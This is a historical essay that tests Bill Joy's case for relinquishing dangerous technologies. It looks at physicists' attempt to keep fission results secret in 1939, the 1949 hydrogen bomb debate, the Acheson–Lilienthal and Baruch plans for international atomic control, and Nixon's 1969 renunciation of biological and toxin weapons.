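People still repeat the exaggerated version of the story. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that companies building superintelligent AI calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. Some press reports, including PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, gave Compton's threshold as one in three million. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) corrects this inversion. The 2026 LessWrong post responded to Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who had written that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they might ignite the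 atmosphere and ran the test anyway.

What actually happened is awkward for Joy's argument, because the physicists did what he wanted scientists to do. Three years before the first atomic test, they noticed that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, told the people in charge, and worked on the problem until they were satisfied. They could do this because the answer could be calculated from physics, but they had no comparable way to find out what Stalin would do.

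### The attempt to keep fission secret

Joy leaves out an earlier episode that is much closer to relinquishment. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, split the uranium nucleus. A bomb would be possible only if each splitting nucleus released more than one neutron, because those neutrons would have to split further nuclei. Szilard, who had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933, saw at once why the number of neutrons mattered. On 2 February 1939 he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists might have to keep such results out of the journals.

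Joliot-Curie's group published evidence of the extra neutrons in March. Szilard had found them too, and he and Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to hold back their own papers. Their colleague Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to ask the group there to do the same, and physicists in Britain were willing to cooperate. Joliot-Curie replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American group had already told the press about its own neutron results. On 22 April his group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. This was too high, but any number well above one made a bomb conceivable. Szilard's side gave up on secrecy and published as well. Within days, physicists in two German cities had written to their government about the military possibilities.

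Restraint succeeded in 1940, when Fermi's group, at Szilard's urging, withheld its measurement of how few neutrons graphite absorbs, which showed that graphite could be used in a reactor. Breit then organised a voluntary system under which American journals sent papers on fission to a committee that could delay them until after the war. The German project chose heavy water over graphite. Some historians credit the secrecy, because a German team had measured graphite's neutron absorption wrongly and had no American figure to correct it. Others argue that German scientists understood the error and that the army rejected pure graphite because of its cost.

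In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme.

The French group's refusal to keep its results secret may be the most useful fact in the atomic story for Joy's purposes. Only a few physicists had to keep the secret, most of them knew one another, and one of the most prominent among them had warned the others about the exact danger. Yet one group defeated the plan because it expected others to publish first. Even the success of 1940 was not relinquishment as Joy defined it, because the Americans stopped publishing their discoveries but kept making them.

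### The hydrogen bomb

The essay also omits what happened after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller, Lawrence and others called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion and might be a thousand times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion.

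Eight members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee met at the end of October 1949, and all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They objected partly because nobody yet had a design that worked, and partly on moral grounds. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never produce the weapon because it could become an instrument of genocide, and that by refusing to build it the country could set an example of limits on war. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it an evil thing in any light. They wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it, and thought such a pledge might work even without inspectors, because an American monitoring system would probably detect any test. They were proposing that countries renounce a weapon before anyone had made it, with a plausible way to verify compliance.

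A majority of the commissioners also opposed the crash programme. But on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. At the meeting where he decided this, he asked whether the Russians could build one, and his advisers said they could.

Scientists then joined the hydrogen bomb project they had opposed. Bethe had turned down Teller's invitation and in February 1950 signed a public protest with eleven other physicists. After the Korean War broke out that summer, he went to work on the bomb, partly hoping to prove that it was impossible. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, and Oppenheimer dropped his objections. He told a security hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and only afterwards argue about what to do with it. His testimony strongly supports Joy's theory of momentum.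 The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of stupidity. Soviet physicists had begun work on the problem before the committee met. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in 1976 that the United States could still have waited safely, because its large fission bombs would have deterred the Soviet Union while the Americans caught up. Both men may be right, in which case restraint would have carried little risk for the United States but would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme. That is a much weaker conclusion than Joy needs.

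### Would abstaining have changed the outcome?

The regrets show that clever and conscientious people can misjudge where their work is leading. Joy's argument also depends on the claim that abstaining would have prevented the result, and the historical record offers little support for that.

When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the discovery of fission had been in print for almost six years. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* recounts that on 30 September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, advised the government that the British and American lead would last no more than three or four years. The Soviet test came four years after Trinity. It came that soon partly because spies helped Soviet scientists copy the American design and Stalin gave the work far greater priority after Hiroshima. If Los Alamos had closed in 1944, the Soviet bomb might have come years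 later. That delay could have mattered a great deal, for example to the 1946 plans for international control that Oppenheimer helped to draft. But Joy wanted to prevent some technologies permanently, and closing Los Alamos would only have delayed the bomb.

Preventing the bomb altogether would have meant stopping before 1939, when nobody had a reason to stop. Hahn and Strassmann were not looking for a weapon when they bombarded uranium with neutrons, which many physicists had expected to produce heavier elements. A rule against dangerous knowledge would have had to identify their experiment as dangerous before anyone knew the result. When Szilard recognised the danger, several laboratories were already a few weeks from the crucial measurement.

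Joy saw one large difference between the atomic scientists' situation and his own. In 2000, he wrote, "we aren't in a war, facing an implacable enemy". People were pursuing the new technologies out of habit, desire, economic competition and a need to know. He meant this as both a reason for hope and a reproach. It works as a moral argument because the Los Alamos scientists could argue that Hitler might get the bomb first, while a nanotechnology company had no comparable justification.

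If the precedent is used to predict what people will do, the difference counts against Joy. Work at Los Alamos did not slow down when the German threat ended, though the continuing war with Japan makes this an imperfect test. The war also made restraint easier in some ways. A single government employed the American bomb scientists and controlled the uranium, so it could have closed the project with one order, while Joy's technologies belonged to competing companies in many countries. The scientists' one successful act of collective restraint, withholding fission papers in 1940, came after war had broken out in Europe, when they shared a fear of Germany. Joliot-Curie's group had received the same request in the spring of 1939, when Europe was still at peace, and published anyway.

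## Why did the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy fail?

The physicists who tried to keep fission research secret in 1939 had to trust every other laboratory to stay quiet. In 1946 the American government considered a plan that depended much less on trust, because one international body would own every uranium mine and plutonium plant. Joy regarded this plan as an early case of relinquishment, and he believed that governments lost their chance to avoid the nuclear arms race when they failed to agree on it.

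### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. In December Stalin agreed that the new United Nations should have a commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. To prepare a policy for the American delegate, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee on 7 January under his deputy, Dean Acheson, with General Groves, Vannevar Bush and James Conant among its members. The committee passed the detailed work to a board of five consultants.

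David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power corporation, chaired the board. Oppenheimer was its physicist, and the other members were company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. They visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos, worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks, and finished on 16 March. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Oppenheimer wrote most of it, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

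The five had expected only to list the options and the weaknesses of each. After a month they agreed on a single plan, which they offered as "a place to begin".

### Why inspection alone would fail

The board started with the most common idea at the time. Nations would promise not to make atomic bombs but would keep mining uranium and running reactors for peaceful purposes, and an international agency would send inspectors to check compliance. After studying this plan in some detail, all five members concluded that it offered no prospect of security.

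Their main technical objection was that a power programme and a bomb programme use the same mines and plants for most of their steps. Inspectors therefore cannot find a violation just by seeing what a lawful plant does. They have to establish, at every site and at all times, that none of the product is going missing. The board had an estimate that one diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. Such a plant separates uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in bombs, from the common form.

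The inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as meters. They would need to know where scientists and technologists were working, and probably to keep track of students too. They would inevitably learn industrial secrets. The board thought Americans would find such inspections as obnoxious as anyone else would.

The board also doubted that good people would want to work as inspectors. They would spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith, and the board expected such work to attract the kind of recruit who had enforced Prohibition in the United States. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science. Its staff could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and a government that meant to cheat would hide the discoveries that made cheating possible.

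The board worried more about rivalry between nations than about any of this. A country that suspected its neighbour of secret work had a strong reason to start some of its own, and permanent teams of foreign inspectors would sustain that suspicion. Barnard and colleagues still thought inspection essential, but they wanted to reduce what inspectors had to look at until the task became manageable.

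### Dangerous work, safe work and denatured fuel

Uranium made this possible because it is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, the only other useful raw material, needs uranium to start one. Rich deposits of both occur only in special geological conditions. The board was confident that this would remain true for at least a decade or two. It also forecast, wrongly, that people might never learn to reproduce the fusion that powers the sun. But a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so controlling uranium would have controlled hydrogen bombs too.

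To decide what needed control, the board asked whether an activity solved one of the main problems of making a bomb, or could do so with small alterations. A bomb maker has to get the raw material, turn enough of it into uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality, and build a weapon from that. The board considered anything that helped significantly with one of these steps dangerous, even if the other steps were under control.

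| Activity | Who could do it | The board's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium, and to a lesser extent thorium | International authority only | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | International authority only | Produces bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting the plutonium | International authority only | Produces bomb material |
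| Research on atomic explosives | International authority only | Leads directly to weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | Adds nothing to a weapons programme |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Nations, under licence | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Large power reactors with denatured fuel | Nations, under licence and some supervision | Turning the fuel into a few bombs would take two or three years |

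*Denaturing* meant mixing the fuel with another isotope of the same element that would spoil it as an explosive but leave it usable in a reactor. Isotopes of an element are chemically almost identical, so a government could not easily remove the unwanted one. The board admitted that a country with large plants and skilled engineers could remove it, and that a better bomb design might one day work with denatured material.

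Scientists outside the board, and General Groves, criticised denaturing soon after the report became public. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a speculative technical fix that later experience has not supported, and suggest that people could have foreseen this in 1946. Denaturing works better for uranium than they allow, because uranium-235 diluted with enough ordinary uranium cannot make a bomb until someone enriches it again. It works less well for plutonium, because weapon designers can use plutonium of mixed isotopes.

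This weakness affects the whole division of labour. The board counted on denatured fuel to leave a large part of atomic power to nations and private companies, though it still expected the authority's own plants to generate about half of the total. Without denaturing, many of the reactors that nations were supposed to run would have been classed as dangerous, and the authority would have had to own them too. The board did expect the line between safe and dangerous activities to change, and wanted the authority to keep reviewing it.

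### How common ownership would give warning

The board's proposed international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, mine the ore, and run all the world's refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. It would lease denatured fuel to governments and approve the design of the reactors that used it.

Under this arrangement, inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions, because only the authority could lawfully mine uranium and any other mine would be a violation. The board called the opening of such a mine a "red light". The general purpose criterion in the later Biological Weapons Convention does the reverse, making legality depend on purpose.

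The board hoped the authority could recruit people as good as those who had worked on the wartime project, because its geologists would survey the world for ore and its engineers would design power stations. Most inspection would happen in the course of other work. For example, an engineer visiting a national reactor to give technical advice would see whether anyone had altered it. If the authority suspected secret work at a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let the authority in.

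The board did not expect the authority to defend its plants, since a United Nations guard could be no more than a token force against the host country's army. The board relied instead on spreading the plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. A seizure would make it clear that the government intended to make bombs, and its rivals could start making them too.

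So the plan offered warning, but no guarantee that nobody would ever build a bomb. The amount of warning depended on what a government took. The board estimated two or three years if a government seized fuel from a denatured power reactor. The authority's plutonium plants offered a much shorter route to a bomb, so the board wanted to keep stocks of pure material as small as possible.

Under the plan, the United States would give up its monopoly in return for good warning if another country tried to build a bomb. The board expected the monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway. The plan required control of raw materials first but left the timing of most other steps to negotiation, including when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee pointed out in its covering letter that even the opening talks would reveal some secrets. It estimated that these might save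 a well-equipped rival as much as a year in a five-year bomb programme.

### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 Truman appointed Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the United Nations commission. Baruch was a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, and Congress and conservatives trusted him. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. After months of argument he kept the outline of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan but changed several of its terms. He presented the result to the commission on 14 June.

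Baruch's best-known change was to call for "immediate and certain" punishment of violators. The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history published by the US Department of Energy. Baruch also wanted to remove the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block its decisions. He thought a simple majority should decide on penalties for atomic violations, so that no country could protect itself from punishment, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

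Baruch also proposed an early survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had disclosed anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. The United States could stop at that stage if it disliked what followed, having learned where the Soviet uranium was and given up very little. As the last step, the United States would guarantee to eliminate its stockpile, but only when the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

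The consultants had already expected the United States to keep its bombs until late in the process, and they did not say whether it would then destroy them or hand them over. But they left the schedule for governments to negotiate, whereas Baruch specified the order that suited the United States best.

Baruch did more harm to the original design with a less famous change, which gave private industry a much larger role in mining and refining. The authority would license and inspect the companies instead of doing the work itself. Once companies could lawfully mine uranium, the existence of a mine would no longer be a warning. Inspectors would again have to find out where the ore was going, a task the board had wanted to spare them.

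Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all saw little point in Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could respond as they liked, up to and including war, and no UN vote would stop them. Wallace objected more strongly to the order of the plan's steps. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. By then Baruch had told the public so often that abolishing the veto was essential that he had little room to compromise.

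### The Soviet reply and the vote

On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko put forward his own plan. States would ban atomic weapons first, and destroy the existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Security Council would oversee two committees, one to exchange scientific information and one to see that states kept the agreement, and the veto would apply to both. Each government would punish violators under its own laws.

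Gromyko's plan left the mines and plants under national control, so it was close to the arrangement that Lilienthal's board had rejected in March, a promise backed by inspections. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that the Soviet government did not expect anyone to accept the plan, and offered it for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

Because Baruch's team did not want to reject the plan openly so early, they leaked their objections to the press. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* focused its first detailed attack on the stages, asking why the United States should keep making bombs through most of the process. In October Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then denounced both Baruch's plan and Baruch personally before the General Assembly.

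On 31 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Council had only eleven members and the commission had twelve.) The decision had no effect without the agreement of the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Baruch resigned in January 1947. By the middle of that year Oppenheimer had lost hope, and he went to Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks. The commission reported a deadlock in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

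### Baruch, Stalin or the Americans?

Joy takes his explanation of the failure from Richard Rhodes, a historian of the atomic bomb. Rhodes admired the Acheson–Lilienthal report because it offered a way to prevent a secret arms race without an armed world government. He blamed Baruch for dooming the plan by adding "conventional sanctions", but thought Stalin's government would almost certainly have rejected it even without them.

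The second half of that judgement is better supported. Most of what the Soviet government feared in Baruch's plan was also in the original. Under either plan, foreigners would travel through the Soviet Union looking for uranium, and the United States would keep its bombs during the search. The authority would answer to a United Nations in which the Americans and their allies had most of the votes. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling body would in reality probably be American. Soviet planners had no reason to expect Lilienthal's authority to be different.

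Stalin also wanted a bomb. Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believe that he was fully committed to building one after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race, because he thought he could catch up or make do with larger conventional forces. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe take that remark from the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an introduction to documents from Stalin's files, mostly about the negotiations in the last three months of 1946. A retired diplomat's recollection is weak evidence on its own, but this one agrees with what Stalin was doing at the time.

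Rhodes's verdict, as Joy quotes it, leaves out American reluctance. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans polled did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent did not think the country could keep it for long. Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. Military planners wanted the bomb because the United States was sending its soldiers home and could not otherwise defend Europe against the Soviet army. Truman lost interest in international control by the middle of 1946, around the time Baruch was presenting his plan, and from then on his administration negotiated for propaganda value. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions.

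The lead that Americans were unwilling to give up was also much smaller than most of them supposed. In January 1946 military planners wrote a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs. At the end of the year the country had about seven. The size of the stockpile was so secret that the planners did not know it, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the number in 1947. We cannot tell whether he would have bargained differently if he had known earlier. He might have concluded that he had less to lose, or needed to build bombs faster.

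Even if both governments had been willing, inspections would have been a serious problem. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them the location of every Soviet atomic plant, at a time when American generals such as Curtis LeMay were arguing for the use of force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Soviet leaders could easily have seen a survey of their uranium as a list of targets, but the Americans could not safely give up their weapons without one.

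Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each probably enough to make the plans fail, and that better policymaking would not have rescued the talks. They think the talks could have succeeded only if history had gone very differently. For example, Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or the United States and the Soviet Union might have been equal in both nuclear and conventional strength. They admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

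Baruch's changes probably did not alter the result, but they made it easier for Stalin to refuse, since he could object to losing the veto and to the stages without saying that he wanted a bomb. If Truman had offered the original plan with a fairer schedule, the world might at least have learned whether Stalin would accept it. Joy claimed that governments lost an opportunity to avoid the arms race, but the evidence that they had one is poor. A better opportunity may have come in 1944, when Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before anyone had a bomb. Neither took his advice, and Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime.

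### What Zaidi and Dafoe learned from the episode

Zaidi and Dafoe are more surprised by how far the plan got than by its failure. In 1946 no other weapon was the subject of serious proposals like these. They attribute the interest to several coinciding causes: people had just seen what the bomb did to two cities, a terrible war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, governments were already building new international institutions, and the physicists were famous and well organised. They conclude that a frightening enough technology can make a radical proposal respectable.

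But support for the plans was shallow. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department. Others backed international control because the public liked it, or because a Soviet refusal would embarrass Stalin, and they dropped it when circumstances changed. In February 1946, a month before the consultants finished, news broke that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets, and public support fell. Zaidi and Dafoe advise anyone attempting something similar to build a coalition of people with different motives and to expect some to leave.

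Physicists drafted the most detailed plan and predicted the Soviet bomb far better than Groves did, but they had little influence inside the White House. Truman disliked Oppenheimer from their first private meeting and afterwards kept him away from policy. The scientists had no effective response when Baruch, a financier, was chosen to present the plan to the United Nations and rewrote it. They were also spending much of their energy on a separate fight in Congress over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home. Joy placed much of his hope in the conscience of scientists, but the scientists of 1946 were conscientious and well informed and still lost control of their plan.

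Zaidi and Dafoe wrote with artificial intelligence in mind, but they list many ways it differs from the bomb. Private companies lead its development, much of the knowledge is public, and businesses around the world already use it. Its accident risks are harder to picture than an explosion, and compliance with an agreement would be harder to check. They thought some other differences might help, because the great powers of 2021 knew more about one another than the Americans and Soviets did in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests. They warn that 1946 is a single case, so its outcome proves little and the behaviour of the people involved is more instructive.

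The failure of the Baruch Plan partly supports Joy's argument for acting early. The problem of stages arose because one country already had the bomb and the other did not. Joy wanted governments to act before anyone had the dangerous technology, when nobody would have a lead to surrender. But the plan received a serious hearing largely because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Although fair terms are easier to write before a disaster, it is harder then to persuade anyone that they are necessary.

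### Was the plan "a form of relinquishment"?

Joy describes the Acheson–Lilienthal plan as "a form of relinquishment", and he is right in the everyday sense of handing something over. Governments would have permanently lost the legal right to mine uranium, make plutonium or own a bomb. No country had ever given up control of an important industry in this way.

Joy defined relinquishment as limiting the pursuit of knowledge, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed nearly the opposite. It noted that responsible people had suggested abandoning atomic energy altogether and outlawing further research, because the dangers so far outweighed the benefits. The report rejected this idea, arguing that any attempt to suppress inquiry would fail and would lead on the way to "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars". It sought instead to use scientists' curiosity to make the system work, by giving the international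 authority interesting research to do.

Some of that research would have been on bombs. The board thought that ignorance about what atomic weapons could do was dangerous, and that the authority had to know of any new method before a government could use it secretly. Barnard and colleagues wrote that once the plan was fully in operation, there would be no more secrets about atomic energy, and they considered this the firmest basis for security. Joy later proposed almost the opposite, restricting access to dangerous information.

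The board's objections to inspection also apply to Joy's 2000 proposal. He wanted inspectors to check competing companies that depended on trade secrets, and hoped that new protection for intellectual property would persuade them to cooperate. Lilienthal's board would have objected that, even with that protection, inspectors would be working against the interests of everyone they visited. The board's solution was to end the competition by putting the dangerous work under one owner. For genetic engineering, that would mean an international agency running the world's riskier laboratories, which Joy did not propose.

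The board's claim that inspecting national plants offered no prospect of security was too strong. Since 1970 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has let countries without nuclear weapons run their own reactors and enrichment plants under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iraq still hid a weapons programme from the agency's inspectors in the 1980s, and North Korea left the treaty and built bombs. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, many fewer than have the industry to make them. Inspection is one reason for that, along with alliances and threats.

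Those inspectors can do their work because they know which materials to follow. The board wrote that if people could get atomic energy from clay, iron or some other common material, protecting the world from its misuse would be "vastly more difficult". Joy's central claim about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics was that they would need no rare materials or large facilities. A laboratory can grow bacteria on sugar, for example, so an international authority could not control them by buying up the raw material, as it could with the world's uranium mines.

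## Why did Nixon give up biological weapons in 1969?

In November 1969, President Nixon gave up the United States' biological weapons without a treaty and without asking any other country to do the same. Joy called this a "shining example of relinquishment", and it is the only one of his precedents in which a government stopped on its own. His explanation was that such weapons had turned out to be very hard to create but easy to copy. In their papers, the officials who made the decision put more weight on other reasons.

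### What the United States had

The American programme began in 1942. Its centre, Camp (later Fort) Detrick in Maryland, had about 250 buildings and 3,400 employees by the end of the war, according to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson in *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (1999). The Army also built a factory near Terre Haute, Indiana, with twelve 20,000-gallon fermentors, to fill anthrax bombs for Britain. The war ended before the factory made any anthrax, and the Army later leased it to industry to make antibiotics.

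In the 1950s the US military wanted to be able to drop anthrax on Soviet cities. To work out how many bombs this would take, it secretly released clouds of non-infectious particles 173 times in Minneapolis, St Louis and Winnipeg, whose climate and layout resembled those of the likely targets. The bomb it meant to use held 536 bomblets, each with a little liquid anthrax and a charge that would turn it into a mist on landing.

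By the late 1960s the US arsenal included seven agents for use against people, according to *Biological warfare*, arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker's review of a history by Ed Regis in Issues in Science and Technology. The bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia were meant to kill, as was botulinum toxin. The other four usually disabled their victims: the microbes behind brucellosis and Q fever, a virus that inflames the brain, and a toxin that causes food poisoning. The arsenal also included fungi for destroying rice and wheat.

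Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas made the agents and loaded them into bomblets, bombs and spray tanks, and the Army tested weapons in the open air at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). Live agents lose strength in storage, so the Army had to replenish its stocks every year.

The military also had good evidence that the weapons could work. In 1964 it ran 20 night-time tests over the Pacific in which a jet sprayed infectious bacteria upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys. In the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

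The purpose of these weapons had never been very clear. According to Al Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014), Franklin Roosevelt accepted chemical weapons only as a deterrent. Eisenhower changed the policy to let the United States consider using chemical or biological weapons in a general war if the president approved. By 1969 the declared policy was not to use lethal agents first, but the arsenal also contained disabling agents that made little sense except in a first strike.

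### From Laird's memo to the announcement

Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, prompted the review. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recommending an immediate study by the National Security Council, in which the president meets his senior defence and foreign policy officials. According to Robert Wampler's summary of the memo in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), Laird expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes to grow.

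In March 1968 nerve gas from a test at Dugway drifted off the range and killed thousands of sheep. American forces in Vietnam were using tear gas and herbicides such as Agent Orange. Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

On 28 May Kissinger ordered the study. It was to cover the threat from other countries, the usefulness of the weapons, the aims of research, and whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Pentagon was slow to deliver its part, so Kissinger extended the deadline to October.

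In the summer of 1969, the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists, completed its own study and recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy the existing stocks and build no new ones. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pressed these conclusions on Kissinger on 22 October. He advised publicizing the decision widely, because he thought years of inconsistent policy had left the public with a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

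The Pentagon halted production during the review. The stocks needed replacing every year, so a long enough halt would have depleted the arsenal without any decision from Nixon.

Kissinger also had private advice from Meselson, a Harvard friend whose laboratory was next to Kissinger's office. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalled running into Kissinger at Boston airport soon after the election. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*, about a lethal organism from space, and Kissinger later told him it had made a big impression on the president. Meselson's memory is not perfect (in the same interview he says Reagan proposed the missile defence treaty that Nixon signed), but Wampler confirms that he gave Kissinger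 studies.

On 30 October Kissinger chaired a group of senior officials that reviewed the draft report before it reached Nixon. His notes for the meeting, reproduced in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, list three choices: keep a full arsenal, keep only the disabling agents, or keep only research. On the last choice, the notes already record "general agreement" on keeping a research programme for defence alone, with a caution that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might want more. The group sent the report back for several changes. One was to distinguish offensive from defensive research more clearly, according to the minutes held by the Nixon Library (2019).

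By the time the National Security Council met on 18 November, the question of biological weapons was easy to settle. A summary of the minutes in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* describes a meeting mostly about chemical weapons, including some discussion of whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. Congress was moving in the same direction, and a military procurement act that restricted the transport and open-air testing of chemical and biological weapons became law the next day.

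Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He pledged that the United States would never use them, would dispose of its stocks and would confine its research to defence. It would also support the aims of a British draft treaty banning them. Nixon made the announcement at the White House, not at Fort Detrick, as Wampler writes. He went to Fort Detrick two years later to turn part of it over to cancer research.

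### Toxins

Nixon's announcement did not cover toxins, poisons that living things produce. Since a toxin cannot reproduce, it resembles a chemical weapon in its effects, and chemists can in principle make one without any organism. The American stock was small. In a December memo, Kissinger's aide Michael Guhin listed 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of the food-poisoning toxin, and tiny research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs thought only the food-poisoning toxin worth developing.

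According to Meselson, there were three positions on toxins. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them however they were made. Laird wanted to keep only those that chemists synthesised, and Kissinger's paper for the president recommended this compromise. The State Department wanted to give up all toxins. Meselson also argued for this in *What Policy for Toxins?*, which the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates to January 1970.

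In February 1970, at his retreat in Key Biscayne, Florida, Nixon rejected the compromise and renounced all toxin weapons. Meselson's paper covered technical matters, such as the weight of artillery shells, and had a section on the president's credibility. There he borrowed a question from a Washington Post editorial, which he remembered as how the president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. (Nixon had not renounced nerve gas, so the original wording was probably different.) Kissinger later told Meselson that only this section mattered to Nixon. If so, Nixon extended the ban to toxins because keeping them would have made his first announcement look foolish.

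### What Nixon kept

The order Kissinger sent to the departments on 25 November, which the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) gives in full, set out what the United States would keep as carefully as what it would give up. With the toxin decision added, US policy was as follows.

| Item | Position after February 1970 |
|---|---|
| Lethal biological weapons | No use, no production, disposal of stocks |
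| Disabling biological weapons | The same |
| Toxin weapons | The same, whether organisms or chemists made the toxin |
| Lethal chemical weapons, such as nerve gas | Kept for deterrence and retaliation, with no first use |
| Disabling chemical weapons | Kept, with a new promise of no first use |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Kept, with no promise about first use |
| Research on defence against biological weapons | Kept, with a safety programme and annual review |
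| Nuclear weapons | Outside the review |
| Civilian biology and medicine | Outside the review |

The ban on disabling agents mattered because a government might argue that a weapon that only makes soldiers ill is humane. The Federation of American Scientists' *The U.S. Government's Interpretation of The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2002) cites evidence from the Nixon years onward that the United States has consistently considered such weapons prohibited.

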